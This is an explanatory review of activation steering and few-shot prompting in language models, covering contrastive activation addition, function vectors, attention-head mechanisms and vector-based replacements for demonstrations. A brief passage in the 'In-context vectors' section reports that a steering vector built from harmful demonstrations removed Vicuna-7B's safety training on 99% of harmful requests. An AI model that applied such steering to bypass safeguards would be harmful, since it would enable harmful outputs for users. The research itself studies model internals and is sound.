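# Activation steering with few-shot and long-context prompts: combined effects on a model's outputs and their quality

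## What is a few-shot prompt, and what is activation steering?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, how probable each possible next fragment is. A program produces an answer by running the network repeatedly, adding one fragment each time. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, and people usually change how a model answers by training it further. Two other methods need less computation and work while the model runs, without changing its weights. In few-shot prompting, a user puts worked examples before the question, and the model tends to follow their pattern. In activation steering, a program adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

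Anyone who steers a model also gives it a prompt, and many prompts now contain long texts. Most experiments on combining steering with few-shot or long prompts date from 2025 and 2026 and use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 70 billion weights, also called parameters. Researchers use these models because steering requires access to the inside of the network, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not give outsiders. A result from a model with 8 billion parameters may not hold for those commercial models.

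### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes 1777. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In Llama 2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model used in much of the research on steering, this vector has 4,096 entries.

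That vector travels through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector it received:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the token's residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's value for one token at one layer is an activation, and steering changes activations.

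The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately, while attention heads, the units in the other part, copy information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how. A head turns the current token's activation into a query, and the activation of every token up to and including the current one into a key. It multiplies the query with each key entry by entry and sums the results, which gives a number that is large when the two match. After rescaling, the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens' activations and adds it to the current token's stream. Attention is the only way an example near the start of a prompt can affect the answer at its end, because the rest of the model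 processes each token separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns logits into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and only three continuations matter: "Paris" with a logit of 5, "Lyon" with 2 and "the" with 1. Their probabilities come out at about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The log odds of "Paris", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of anything else, are about 2.7. Adding 1 to the logit of "Paris" adds exactly 1 to its log odds, whereas the change in its probability depends on where it started: large near one half, tiny near 0 or 1. For this reason researchers who compare ways of biasing a model often work in log odds.

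### Examples in the prompt

Here is a small few-shot prompt:

```
Japan → Tokyo
Kenya → Nairobi
Peru → Lima
France →
```

Each completed line is a demonstration, or shot, so this is a three-shot prompt. It contains no instruction, yet a competent model will continue with "Paris". If the three lines had paired countries with currencies, the model would probably have continued with "euro". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the text before the last line differs. This adaptation to the prompt is called in-context learning.

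Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as would fit (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gaps between the three conditions often widened as models grew, which is one reason that few-shot results from small models may not hold for large ones.

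Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" to mean 10 to 100 demonstrations, because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Later models accept 128,000 tokens or more, and a few-shot prompt now usually has a handful of demonstrations, while a many-shot prompt has dozens, hundreds or even thousands. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that many-shot prompts bring substantial gains over few-shot prompts on various tasks. The gains do not continue indefinitely. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of the questions in the science test OpenBookQA correctly with 256 demonstrations and 73% with 512. The performance of Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, also peaked at 256 demonstrations on a language-inference task and then slowly declined.

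Few-shot examples can demonstrate a character as well as a task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each followed by the "Yes" or "No" that a character such as a psychopath would give. These prompts are the easiest to compare with steering, because a steering vector can target the same character.

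### Building and adding a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It has four steps.

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Panickssery and colleagues used two-option questions with the answer already filled in. To capture short-sightedness, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week; one copy ends with the letter of the impatient option, the other with the letter of the patient one.
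2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one chosen layer and one token position, here that of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations of the texts that show the behaviour, average those of the texts that do not, and subtract the second mean from the first. The result is the steering vector d.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, replace the activation v at the chosen layer with v + m·d, where m is the steering strength. The later layers carry on from the shifted activation.

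An example with two pairs and two-dimensional activations illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the first entry of each activation tracks how short-sighted the answer is, and the second mostly tracks whether the letter is A or B.

| | Impatient answer | Patient answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1), letter B | (1, 5), letter A | (2, −4) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 6), letter A | (1, 0), letter B | (4, 6) |
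| Mean | (4, 3.5) | (1, 2.5) | d = (3, 1) |

The two texts in a pair share the same question, so subtracting their activations removes the question's contribution but not that of the answer letter. The impatient option is B in one pair and A in the other, so the letter's contribution has opposite signs and mostly cancels in the mean. The leftover 1 in the second entry is noise, and more pairs would shrink it. For this reason, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs, while an earlier method, Activation Addition, took its vector from a single pair of prompts.

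If a new prompt's activation is v = (1, 2), the steered activation is (4, 3) at m = 1, (7, 4) at m = 2, and (−2, 1) at m = −1. Steering with m = −1 should make the answer more patient. At m = 0 the model runs as usual.

### Layer, token positions and strength

Anyone who applies the recipe has to settle three things that it leaves open, and papers settle them differently.

Researchers choose the layer by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with m = 1 and m = −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They guess that the model has already used the information by then. Bigelow and colleagues likewise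 found that steering typically has a clear effect at only one or a few layers.

When a prompt contains demonstrations, it matters which token positions the steering vector is added to. Panickssery and colleagues added it only at positions after the user's prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends their work to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, adds it at every token. Adding the vector only after the prompt leaves the demonstrations' activations unchanged and shifts only the answer, while adding it at every token also shifts the demonstrations and the keys that later attention heads compute from them. Two experiments described as "few-shot plus steering" can therefore have treated the demonstrations differently.

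Strengths are hard to compare across papers because the model receives only the product m·d, so a vector twice as long at half the strength gives the same result. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, though not across layers, but some papers don't rescale. The usable range also differs by behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect grew smoothly with m between −3 and 3 for three "dark" personality traits, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two kinds of moral nihilism. At much larger strengths, the model's choice between "Yes" and "No" moved towards 50/50, even after many demonstrations.

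### The assumption behind steering

Adding the same d to every activation makes sense only if the linear representation hypothesis holds, meaning that the model encodes the behaviour as a direction and moving along it from any starting point means more of the behaviour. In the toy example, the dot product of v and d measures how far v lies in the direction of d. Steering with m = 1 raises it from 5 to 15, and would raise it by 10 for any other v. If the later layers use this product to determine the behaviour, steering has a predictable effect that does not depend on the prompt.

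Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all features linearly, from a weak one, in which they represent only some features linearly. The strong version is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so adding one fixed vector cannot move every day to the next. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In a model trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent with 99% accuracy.

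Two further points from the survey weaken the support for steering. First, a classifier may be able to read a feature from the activations even if the model doesn't use that feature, and steering works only if the model uses it. Second, the theoretical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, but steering works best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

Steering experiments also support this. Braun built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found steering more reliable where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations lay well apart along d. Braun attributes the less reliable cases to one straight line being too crude an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on one small model,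 phi-4-mini-instruct. They could not tell whether the model represents the behaviours non-linearly, whether their vectors were poor, or whether the model lacks such concepts.

### Two biases on one output

A third technique, logit steering, directly changes the scores (logits) of the possible next tokens instead of the activations. A common form computes the logits with and without some instruction or text in the prompt and amplifies the difference by a guidance strength g.

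All of these methods change the same next-token probabilities, so when two are used together, their effects may add up, one may make the other redundant, or they may interfere. Panickssery and colleagues gave an early hint by combining steering with written instructions, after demonstrations had worked less well in their first trials. They measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave to the answer showing a behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, it was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with an instruction, 0.83 with a steering vector and 0.93 with both. In log odds, the instruction added about 1.0, the vector about 1.3, and both together 2.3, almost exactly the sum. For refusal, however, the instruction alone gave 0.95, and adding the vector lowered this to 0.92.

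The bias can also reduce the quality of the model's outputs. At m = 1 and m = −1, the same model's average probability for the correct answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved from 0.63 to between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the behaviour and the sign. At larger strengths, both human readers and the model that graded the free-form text found that its quality fell, so Panickssery and colleagues capped m. If examples in the prompt can produce part of the intended change in behaviour, a smaller m might be enough, and quality might fall less. But the examples might equally push the model in a direction it was already going, which would add little to the effect and leave the loss of quality just as large.

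## What do examples in a prompt change inside the model?

Whether the effects of examples and a steering vector add up depends partly on how the examples change the activations. When a prompt ends in "France →", the model computes its answer from the activation at the arrow, and information from the earlier lines can reach that position only through attention heads. Several groups have traced this path since 2023, and a small share of the heads seems to account for most of the examples' effect. The combined output of these heads can be added to the activations on another prompt, like a steering vector.

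### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a crude test. They took many few-shot prompts that demonstrate antonyms, averaged the activation of the last token at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and added this average to the activations for a prompt that contained only a new word. GPT-J then produced the word's opposite in 24.3% of cases. A whole activation contains much besides the task, so they went on to look for the heads that supply the task:

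1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task, keeping only those that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that a prompt might read "Japan → Lima, Kenya → Tokyo". The pairs no longer demonstrate the task, and the correct answer to the final question becomes less probable.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If "Paris" goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.15.
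4. Repeat this for every head over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by their average effect.
5. For each task, sum the average outputs of the top-ranked heads.

The sum is called the task's function vector, and the top-ranked heads are called function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

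They then added the function vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. This is the steering operation from the previous section, with the function vector as d, applied at one position. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
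|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model answers correctly with ten good examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. The vector recovers nearly all of that ability when the prompt contains shuffled examples, which still show the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer.

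The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time, and 67.7% of the time after Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector. Adding it in the late layers has little effect, so they infer that the vector triggers computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) supports this with a more direct test, in which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. A function vector taken from ten-shot prompts raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. With nine later attention heads switched off, the same function vector gave only 13%.

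At about the same time as Todd and colleagues, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found a similar result with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran a few-shot prompt with a dummy question at the end, took the last arrow's entire activation at one middle layer, and used it to replace the arrow's activation in a prompt with a real question and no examples. Over 18 tasks with one-token answers and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this "task vector" kept 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, whereas the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. They also gave LLaMA models examples of one task while inserting the vector of another, and the models followed the inserted vector in 77–95% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks. But replacing the activation also removes the information it already held from the examples, so this is a weaker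 test of vector against examples than adding a vector would be.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, researchers usually explained in-context learning with a simpler mechanism, the induction head. This is an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes it more likely to come next. If a text mentions "Ana Petrov" and later "Ana" again, an induction head attends from the second "Ana" to "Petrov" and raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next. Researchers score a head by feeding the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how much of the head's attention, at each token in the second copy, falls on the token that came next in the first.

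This kind of copying cannot by itself answer "France →", because "Paris" does not occur earlier in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score had no overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Yet the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head is at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head is at around the same percentile for the function-vector score.

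Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy, but mostly because some of them scored high on both measures. When the top function-vector heads were left in place, disabling induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

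Part of the earlier disagreement arose because researchers measured different things. The research that credited induction heads measured the difference in a model's prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrinks as models grow. So a model can lose some of its ability to use a long text while its few-shot accuracy barely changes.

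More recent work on longer texts has found similar results. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did. Over a context of 4,096 tokens, the damage from disabling function-vector heads soon levelled off, but the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position and ended up larger in the two non-standard models. A model may therefore rely on different heads for a long document than for a short list of examples.

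The type of task also matters. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied classification, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", with eight examples in the prompt and models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They separated attention heads that promote the set of possible labels from heads that favour the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the top 3% of the label-set heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the correct-label heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers within the label set. Induction heads overlapped strongly with the label-set heads, and disabling them had a similar effect.

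This may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, though it appears to. In classification, the answer usually appears in the prompt as the label of one of the examples, so copying helps the model a lot. Yin and Steinhardt also saw accuracy fall when they disabled induction heads, including those that also act as function-vector heads. Their result seems a better guide to tasks where the model has to produce a new word than to questions with two fixed answers.

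Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then declined; no head changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They cannot rule out that some heads do both jobs, although that would not easily explain the heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores.

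### From separate examples to one vector

Todd and colleagues' function vector is an average over many prompts, which hides how the examples in a single prompt combine. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how examples combine inside Gemma 2 2B on five tasks by blocking attention between chosen parts of the prompt. They found that in the lower layers, each example's answer takes in information from its own question and from earlier examples. In the higher layers, attention heads at the last token collect information from all of these answers.

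The second step alone was enough for at least 85% of the model's normal accuracy on three tasks. For capitalization and for capitals of countries, accuracy fell below 60% of normal when the examples could not exchange information. Bakalova and colleagues could replace an example's contribution with one from a different valid example without any loss, so the heads at the last token collect the relation that an example shows, not its particular words. When the task was to name an athlete's sport, even examples that paired athletes with the wrong sports worked almost as well as correct ones, presumably because an athlete followed by a sport makes the task clear.

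Attention at the last token also did not favour examples that resembled the question. If it had, the vector would depend on the question, and a vector taken from one prompt would work poorly in another.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took up the second step and asked whether the examples simply add. They used six models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, and ten tasks with 3, 5 or 10 examples. The function vector of a single prompt is, in their definition, the sum of what the function-vector heads output at its last token. To find one example's share, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and to the question, and recorded the function vector again. This gives one vector vᵢ for each example. They then looked for weights w that make

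function vector of the full prompt ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

as accurate as possible, with a single set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The weights therefore depend on an example's position, not on the words in it.

In Gemma 2 2B, the study's main model, the sum was close to the real function vector. The mean cosine between them was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and the mean R², the share of variation that the sum reproduces, was at least 0.875. When added to a prompt without examples, the sum also recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gives.

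The match was not guaranteed, even though an attention head's output is a weighted sum by construction. The weights come from a softmax and depend on the whole prompt, so removing one example could change the attention on all the others. Wang and colleagues also ran two controls. When they scrambled the directions of the example vectors, the match disappeared. When they used example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 and R² 0.70–0.80. Much of the good fit therefore comes from examples of the same task producing similar vectors, while the individual examples account for a smaller but consistent remainder.

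Wang and colleagues ran a small check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and real vectors ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, and R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. The reconstructed vector achieved between 82% and 112% of the real one's accuracy. The lowest of these fits are no better than those obtained in shorter prompts using examples from the wrong prompts. Additivity at 20 shots is therefore plausible but not well established. The study did not test prompts with a hundred examples, where the probability of the demonstrated behaviour follows an S-shaped curve.

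A head's attention weights sum to one however many examples there are, so a new example largely takes weight from the others. If all the examples show the same task, the head's weighted sum changes less and less as their number grows. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy may explain the diminishing returns from extra examples, but they did not test this. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) contains a related conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and has the same effect as one representative example.

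### A worked sum with an ambiguous example

Some examples fit more than one task. In a prompt that demonstrates past tenses, "let → let" is correct, but it fits copying the word unchanged equally well. As an invented illustration, suppose a prompt has three examples, and the function-vector heads produce vectors with two entries, the first for "put the verb into the past tense" and the second for "copy the word".

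| Example | Its vector | Weight if later examples count more | Weight if clear examples count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| make → made | (4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| swim → swam | (5, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| let → let | (1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | (2.8, 2.3) | (4.2, 0.9) |

With the weights in the third column, the past tense is only slightly ahead of copying, because the ambiguous example comes last. The weights in the fourth column make the task fairly clear, although the three vectors are the same.

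Adding a steering vector to the last token after these heads have written their output only adds a term to the sum. Adding it earlier, or at every token, can also change the weights of the examples. Even where the vectors simply add at this point, the later layers are nonlinear, and Wang and colleagues explicitly leave open what happens there.

### How the weights shift

Both columns of weights match observations by Wang and colleagues. They blocked attention between examples, and between the examples and the question, but left attention within each example and from the last token intact. The heads then showed a recency bias, attending more to later examples. For capitals of countries with five examples, the fitted weights rose from 0.16 for the first example to 0.31 for the last. With attention between examples restored, they were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. At ten examples, on most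 ordinary tasks, the centre of the heads' attention moved forward in the prompt by about half an example, and the attention remained spread almost evenly.

When the prompt is ambiguous, the heads instead give more attention to clear examples. Wang and colleagues built prompts with roughly two ambiguous examples for each clear one, for past tenses, capitalization, translation into French and Japanese, and the conversion of simplified into traditional Chinese characters. They varied the positions of the clear examples so that recency could not explain the result. The clear examples received more attention even when the examples were isolated from each other. The keys are responsible for this, because when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of clear ones, the extra attention disappeared and the recency bias returned.

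Restoring attention between examples made the preference for clear examples much stronger. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, when the examples were isolated from each other, the clear ones received 32% of the attention that went to examples, barely above an even share of 30%. With attention between examples restored, they received 61%. In five-example prompts, the combined fitted weight of the two clear examples rose from 0.52 to 0.89.

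The shift has a large effect on answers. Bakalova and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on past-tense prompts in which seven of ten examples were ambiguous, and the intact model was right 95% of the time. When the examples could not exchange information, accuracy dropped to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the verb. Under the same restriction, accuracy on ordinary past-tense prompts was 93%. Replacing what the last token read from the ambiguous examples made little difference. Replacing what it read from the clear ones greatly hurt performance, even when the replacement came from a prompt made up entirely of clear examples. To outweigh the ambiguous examples, the clear ones evidently have to receive information that ambiguous ones came before them.

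### Routing or content?

Exchange of information between examples could improve a function vector in two ways. It could change the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each example receives, or the values, which are the content that a head copies from the examples it attends to. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues recorded queries, keys and values in an intact run and in a run with isolated examples. They then paired the queries and keys from each run with the values from each run, and measured the accuracy of the four resulting function vectors when added to prompts without examples.

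Write F(1,0) for the accuracy with queries and keys from the intact run and values from the isolated one, and so on for the other combinations. The contribution of routing is its average gain over both settings of the values:

routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Swapping routing and content in the formula gives the contribution of content. If the accuracies were F(0,0) = 40%, F(1,0) = 60%, F(0,1) = 45% and F(1,1) = 68%, routing would contribute ½(20 + 23) = 21.5 points and content ½(5 + 8) = 6.5 points, for a total gain of 28 points.

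Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and position of the clear examples, routing contributed at least 5 points in 146 and content did in 56, including three where routing did not. The results are less clear for ordinary tasks, where neither contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations. Changes in content sometimes made the function vector worse, and Wang and colleagues do not know when to expect this.

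They also checked where the query at the last token gets its information. On most ambiguous tasks, though not capitalization, swapping the examples for those of an unrelated task hurt far more than swapping the word in question. So in most of these prompts, the examples largely determine which examples count.

The sum over heads also hides some opposing effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) sorted heads that respond to the examples' labels by whether they make the correct answer more or less likely. In three Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two artificial rule-following tasks, switching off the heads that make it less likely improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case the two groups cancelled almost exactly, so switching off both barely changed the average log odds of the correct answer. Before any heads were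 switched off, the models were only a little better than chance, at 55–61% on questions with two answers. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so the result is more a caution about sums over heads than a finding about function vectors themselves.

### What the tasks leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that map one word or short name to another. Wang and colleagues describe their own as "discrete mapping toy tasks". A single activation at the last token almost completely determines a one-word answer, but for a longer answer the model must gather information again at each new token.

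Some short tasks require more than looking up a word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts where every sum is off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". Six heads together write a "+1" into the activation of the equals sign, each supplying a different piece. This resembles a function vector, but the model has to apply it on top of ordinary addition. Todd and colleagues tried to build combined tasks by adding and subtracting function vectors. To get "the capital of the last country in a list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, the combined vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten real examples. The same method produced the right answer 7% of the time for "the antonym of the last word", compared with 25% for examples.

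Open-ended text may require different heads from classification. Yang and colleagues had one model write short film reviews with a given sentiment and another rate them for sentiment and coherence. Vectors from the heads that favour the correct label did clearly better than vectors from the label-set heads, the reverse of the result in classification.

The character prompts of Bigelow and colleagues fall between these cases. The answer is a single "Yes" or "No", but the examples share a personality rather than a rule that links one word to another. None of the additivity experiments used such prompts, so it is an assumption that a character builds up in the activations the way "capital of" does.

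## Can a steering vector do the work of the examples?

Every example in a prompt uses memory and computation. The model stores a key and a value for each example token at every layer, and each new token of the answer attends to all of them. On simple word tasks, a function vector restores much of what the examples contribute, so several groups have tried to replace the examples with a vector. Their methods differ in how they extract the vector from the examples and inject it into the model.

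### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, treat a demonstration as a pair of texts x and y, for instance an offensive comment and an inoffensive paraphrase of it. To extract the vector, they run the model on x and y separately, take the last token's activations at all layers, and subtract those of x from those of y. Five pairs give five differences Δ₁ to Δ₅. The in-context vector is the unit vector h that maximises

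(1/k) Σᵢ (h · Δᵢ)²,

where k is the number of pairs. CAA would average the differences, whereas this rule (the first principal direction) picks the line along which they extend furthest. To inject the vector, they add m times its part for each layer to every token at that layer, and then rescale each activation to its original length.

The main test was to paraphrase 670 offensive comments, with five demonstrations. A classifier measured how many outputs were still toxic, and ROUGE-1 measured word overlap with a human-written paraphrase.

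| | Falcon-7B, toxic | Falcon-7B, ROUGE-1 | Llama 7B, toxic | Llama 7B, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 79.8% | 72.6 | 71.6% | 73.2 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 73.1% | 73.6 | 66.8% | 74.2 |
| Light fine-tuning on the five examples | 52.8% | 61.4 | 48.9% | 57.3 |
| In-context vector, m = 0.1 | 34.8% | 65.8 | 39.5% | 66.0 |

The vector removed far more toxicity than the examples did, but its outputs were further from the references. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the references themselves, which are mostly the original sentences with the toxic words deleted, while a less toxic model paraphrases more freely. The vector also beat the examples at making informal sentences formal. Llama 7B succeeded 17.5% of the time with no examples, 33.0% with five examples and 48.3% with the vector.

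These comparisons somewhat overstate the vector's advantage, because few-shot prompting was a weak baseline. Five examples lowered toxicity by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The experimenter can also raise the vector's strength, a setting that prompts lack. When Liu and colleagues used harmful demonstrations to break the safety training of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, examples in the prompt succeeded on 44% of harmful requests. The vector succeeded on 50% at strength m = 0.10 and on 99% at m = 0.20.

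### Implicit in-context learning

Changing the style of a text is a different problem from getting a right answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, worked on text classification, where accuracy is easy to measure. They run the model on each demonstration separately and record, at its last token, the output of the attention part and of the feed-forward part of every layer. Averaging over the demonstrations gives two vectors per layer, ā and f̄, and the order of the examples no longer matters. For a new question without examples, each layer then computes

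activation after the layer = activation before it + (λ₁ā + β₁a) + (λ₂f̄ + β₂f),

where a and f are the layer's ordinary outputs for the current token. With λ = 0 and β = 1, this is the unmodified model.

Each layer has four of these scalars, so Llama 2 7B has 128. Li and colleagues start them at λ = 0.1 and β = 1, then adjust them by gradient descent on the same demonstrations to make the correct labels more probable. This takes one to two minutes on one GPU and only needs to be done once per task.

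On nine classification datasets, mostly with five examples per class, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% with no examples, 76.4% with examples in the prompt and 75.1% with this method. The method also needs much less storage. It keeps about 262,000 numbers (2 × 4,096 × 32) in total, whereas the examples need that many for every token, or about 131 million for 500 tokens.

The average depends heavily on one dataset, in which the model has to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Few-shot prompting scored 52.6% on it, barely above chance, and the vector method scored 73.8%. Without this dataset, the averages are 79.3% for few-shot prompting and 75.3% for the vector method. On a dataset of emotions in short dialogues, the vector method scored 12 points lower than few-shot prompting.

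How much the vector itself contributes is also debatable. When Li and colleagues extracted it from demonstrations with random labels, accuracy was still 74.4%. When they trained the scalars on random labels, accuracy fell to 46.9%, which is worse than with no examples. So the method seems to learn which labels go with which texts mainly through the 128 trained scalars. Replacing the vector with random noise gave 34.6%, so its content does matter, but the method is closer to very light fine-tuning than to plain steering. Li and colleagues also tried two methods without trained scalars. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues reached 66.2%, and an adapted in-context vector reached 64.4%.

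Li and colleagues tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and name open-ended generation and multi-step reasoning as hard extensions.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that an injected task vector acts like one demonstration that blends all the original ones. This gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with some tasks. In a simplified linear model, the answer to a question x is Wx, and a single blended demonstration (x₀, y₀) yields W = y₀x₀ᵀ, so every answer is a multiple of y₀.

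Suppose a task runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, so that W must turn a into b and b into a. Both results are multiples of y₀, so b = c·a for some number c. Then Wb = c·Wa = c·b = c²·a. This must equal a, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that a single demonstration can convey in this model are therefore copying and reversing the sign.

Llama 7B behaved much as this predicts. With ten examples in the prompt, it switched the case of letters correctly every time. A task vector got 91% for lower to upper case and 99% for the reverse, but only 55% when one task included both directions. In that task it usually produced the right letter, but in a random case. The exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, against 83% with examples), roughly as expected if an antonym is a kind of sign reversal. Real models are not linear, though, and the examples also did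 poorly on some two-way tasks, such as switching verbs between present and past tense, where accuracy was 52% with examples and 33% with the vector.

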